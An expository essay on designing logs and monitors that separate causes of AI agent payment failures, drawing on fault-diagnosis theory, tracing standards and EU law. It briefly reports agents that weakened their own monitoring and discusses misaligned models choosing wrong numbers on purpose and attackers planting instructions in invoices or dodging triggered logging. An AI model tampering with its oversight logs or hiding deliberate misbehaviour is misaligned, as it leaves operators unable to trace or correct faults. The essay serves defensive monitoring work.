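An engineer may want the mask with the fewest labels that keeps a system diagnosable. Cassez and Tripakis, in *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers*, prove that this problem is also NP-complete. Their proofs use two hard graph problems, clique and colouring. Choosing labels resembles colouring a map because events that the monitor must tell apart can't share a label. Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003), in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*, use a weaker standard, under which a mask is good enough if merging any more labels would lose the required property. Engineers can find such a mask in polynomial time.

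The source column in the invoice table is a mask because it has a 0 both when 4417 came from the contact tool, as in U and C, and when 4417 has no source in the record, as in M. Suppose the log instead recorded the actual source, at the same cost of 2.

| Cause | Source of 4417 | Identifier binding |
|---|---|---|
| U | Contact tool | 0 |
| I | Invoice | 0 |
| C | Contact tool | 1 |
| M | None found | 0 |

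These two records separate the four causes and total 3, half the earlier figure. With D included, the operator would still need the document text, and the total would be 13 instead of 16. But this smaller total relies on identifying U by elimination. If the address book had only one Alice and listed the wrong number for her, the monitor would wrongly attribute the failure to the user's request. Recording how many contacts matched would prevent that mistake.

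### What the table takes for granted

The table assumes that every record is reliable. Suppose the log contains an entry only when the answer is yes, and 5% of entries get lost. Then 5% of type U runs look like model errors. Losing the document entry is worse because the row for I then matches the row for D, and an attack looks like a legitimate invoice with an old number.

An operator can avoid much of this by also recording "no" answers, so that a missing entry looks different from a 0. When an entry is missing, the monitor can then report that the cause is either I or D. *Selecting Observation Platforms for Optimized Anomaly Detectability under Unreliable Partial Observations* (Lin, Garcia and Yoo) addresses the general problem of balancing the cost of sensors against how well a diagnoser performs when the sensors are unreliable.

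The table also assumes one fault at a time. If two contacts matched and the tools also used different numbering, both columns would contain a 1 and the monitor could report both faults. But a model error adds no 1 to any column, so the monitor would miss it whenever another fault was present.

A row of zeros shows only that the records contain no sign of the other listed causes. A misaligned model that chose 4417 on purpose would have the same row as one that made a slip, and a model that took the number from a legitimate invoice without permission would have the same row as D. *Sensor placement for maximum fault isolability* places sensors using a coarse description of a machine, and notes that such methods give only best-case results. The invoice table is also a best case, so it can show that a set of records is too small, but it can't guarantee that a set that separates the causes in the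 table will also separate them in real runs.

### Recording more only when it would help

A fixed set of sensors may record a lot of useless data. Cassez and Tripakis describe a system with two possible runs. In the faulty run, event *a* happens and then *b*, while in the healthy run *b* happens and then *a*. A monitor that always watches the same events must watch both to tell the runs apart. A dynamic observer, which can change what it watches after each observation, needs to watch only one at a time. It watches for *a* first, then switches to *b* once *a* occurs. If *b* follows, the fault has occurred. In the healthy run, *b* has already happened by then, so the observer never sees it.

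Cassez and Tripakis (2010), in *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, measure the cost of such an observer by the average number of events it watches. If *L<sub>i</sub>* is the set it watches after *i* steps, a run of *n* steps costs

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}|L_i|.$$

The observer's overall cost is the highest such average over very long runs. Computing it for a given observer takes polynomial time, and so does checking whether the observer can diagnose every fault.

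Designing the observer is much harder. Cassez and Tripakis treat it as a game in which one player chooses the events to watch and the other tries to build an ambiguous pair, made up of a healthy run and a run whose fault lies more than *k* steps back. Any strategy with which the first player can always prevent such a pair is a working observer. The method finds every observer that works within the delay *k* and can pick the one that needs the least monitoring. But its running time is doubly exponential in the number of events. One factor in it is about 65,000 for four events and more than 4 billion for five.

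The invoice example doesn't need this computation. The document text matters only if the number came from the document, so the operator can keep the other three records for every run and add the text only for runs that took the number from the document. If 5% of payments use a number from an invoice, the average cost is 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 6.5 instead of 16. The worst-case cost, which Cassez and Tripakis's measure uses, is still 16, because every payment might take its number from an invoice.

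The assistant reads the invoice before it writes the payment call, so the text has already passed through by the time the source of the number is known. A dynamic observer can't recover an event it wasn't watching, so the software has to hold the text until the assistant proposes a payment, then store or delete it. That wait lasts seconds, but if the trigger were Alice's complaint, the software might have to hold every invoice for weeks.

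Delays can also make a monitor miss a fault it would otherwise detect. In an example from *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems* (Hou, Weng and Li, 2023), event *b* happens, then a fault, then event *a*. When the monitor detects *b*, it switches on the sensor for *a*. If the signal for *b* arrives late and the command to switch on the sensor also takes time, *a* can happen before the sensor is on. The monitor has then recorded only *b*, which could also have come from a run without a fault. The paper requires a switching plan to work for every possible delay up to a stated limit.

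An operator who turns on detailed logging after a suspicious message may also miss the agent's next tool call, since the agent may make it before the change takes effect. Pausing the agent until the logging has started would solve this, but it would not recover the earlier steps, where delayed-binding faults like those Zhu and Pu planted begin.

Some faults never produce a warning. In case C every call succeeds, and an attacker who knows what triggers detailed logging can try to avoid triggering it, so it makes sense to also record a random sample of ordinary runs in full. Investigators can also compare failed runs with these, and having such a comparison helped models recognise some of the faults that Zhang, Li and colleagues injected.

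Timestamps are an easy way to reduce the number of events a monitor has to watch. In one of Cassez's examples, a monitor without a clock has to watch for both *b* and *c* after it sees *a*. With a clock, it can watch only for *b* if *a* came early and only for *c* if *a* came late. Finding the smallest set is PSPACE-complete for a system with clocks, so it is probably even harder than for a system without them.

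### What logging standards record

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have been changing quickly. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the separate event for each chat message with three fields: system instructions, input messages and output messages. Later versions added details of tool calls, a record type for document retrieval, and conventions for MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice now directs readers to a separate repository for the conventions. The software company TrueFoundry describes that repository as still in development and says recording content remains optional.

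Content logging was also off by default before the move. Even when an operator turned it on, the record of a document search only had to include an identifier and a relevance score for each document, so it could lack the documents' text.

OpenInference has fields for inputs and outputs, messages, tool parameters and the content of retrieved documents. Its software records this content unless the operator sets an option to hide it. An operator who keeps the default settings will therefore have more evidence about causes than one who hides the content, but also more private data to protect.

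| Record | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
|---|---|---|
| Document text | In the tool's result, off by default | In the tool's output, on by default |
| Source of the account number | No field | No field |
| Matching contacts | In the tool's result, off by default | In the tool's output, on by default |
| Identifier binding | No field | No field |

Once the log has the tools' arguments and results, an investigator can often find where a number came from by searching for it. If 4417 appears in the invoice and nowhere else before the payment, the agent probably got it from the invoice. If it appears in two places, the search doesn't show which one the agent used.

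Identifier binding is harder to reconstruct, because the trace may never record who 4417 refers to in the payment tool. The tool descriptions might help if they specify which numbering each tool uses. OpenTelemetry has an optional field for these descriptions but recommends against filling it by default because it can be large.

Wang's *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap. One agent registers a tool called "normalize_data" that writes the year first in dates. Another agent later calls a tool by that name, expecting the month first, and an ordinary log shows a successful call. Wang compared ordinary logs, which recorded tool calls, inputs, outputs and errors, with logs that also recorded changes to the tool registry, what triggered each event, and how effects spread. The ordinary logs covered 25% of the relevant hidden state and the fuller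 logs 75%. The experiment's design fixed both figures in advance, so they don't measure how much better engineers would diagnose real faults with the fuller logs. The example does illustrate that a log of every input and output can still omit what a name referred to.

### Storage, privacy and altered records

Logging full content takes a lot of space. In one of Zhang and colleagues' traces, the record of a single operation was 13,802 characters. They condensed it to one 245-character line so that a model could read the whole trace. The line keeps the operation's name, its duration, and the length and first few words of its output. That would be enough to find a slow or repeated call, but it would leave out an instruction planted in the middle of an invoice. OpenTelemetry also lets software shorten long messages, which carries the same risk.

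For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the trace. The operator can then give engineers access to the trace without letting them read customers' invoices. The software can also save the content for runs whose traces the operator chose not to keep. But the version published before the move has no common format for the references, so a monitor built for one system may not be able to follow those in another.

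Some diagnoses don't need the private values. To tell case M from case C, a monitor has to check whether the number in the payment call matches the one the contact tool returned. The log can hold a fingerprint of each number instead of the number, and the monitor can compare the fingerprints. An ordinary fingerprint would give little protection, because there are only 10,000 four-digit numbers and anyone could try them all. The operator would need a keyed fingerprint, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

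Software could likewise store only the answer to "Does this invoice contain an order to pay someone?" and delete the invoice. This takes little storage and is fairly private, but nobody can later check whether the answer was right.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. An operator can keep some records longer than others. Suppose it deletes invoice texts after 30 days and keeps the other three records for a year. If Alice complains on day 60, the investigator can still separate every pair of causes except I and D.

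Records are also of little use if someone can change them without being detected. A common protection is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches its fingerprint. A person or agent able to rewrite the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the operator also has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint where that person or agent can't change it. This matters for agents that have access to their own monitoring, like the two that weakened OpenAI's.

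The operator can delete an invoice without breaking such a chain if the chain contains only a keyed fingerprint of each document and the document itself is stored separately. But the chain protects an entry only after it has been written. If the log relies on the model's own account of where a number came from, the chain will preserve that account even if it is mistaken or dishonest. It is safer for the harness to record the source.

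### What the law and incident reports ask for

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public services, but probably not an assistant that pays invoices. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help the companies that supply and use the system monitor it. Those companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

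The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal left unchanged what Article 12 requires a log to contain.

Article 12 lists required log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 gives the purposes of the logs but not the fields they must contain. A log that reveals a dangerous situation could arguably comply even if it were consistent with several causes.

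The Act's rules on serious incidents deal more directly with causes. A supplier must report such an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the link that triggers a report is between the whole system and the harm, so a supplier could establish that its agent sent the money to the wrong person without knowing whether the request, the invoice, the numbering or the model was at fault.

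In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend that companies keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and give them to investigators on request to help work out why an incident happened. They divide causes into system factors, such as the training data, contextual factors, such as a prompt injection, and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. They note that public incident reports usually lack sensitive evidence such as the agent's written reasoning.

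This is the only standard, law or proposal described here that recommends keeping records in order to separate causes. Its categories are broader than those in the invoice table, since an unclear request and a plain model error could both count as misunderstanding the user. The recommended records could still separate those two if the activity log included what the address book returned. Information about the tools would reveal case C only if it covered how each tool numbers its payees.
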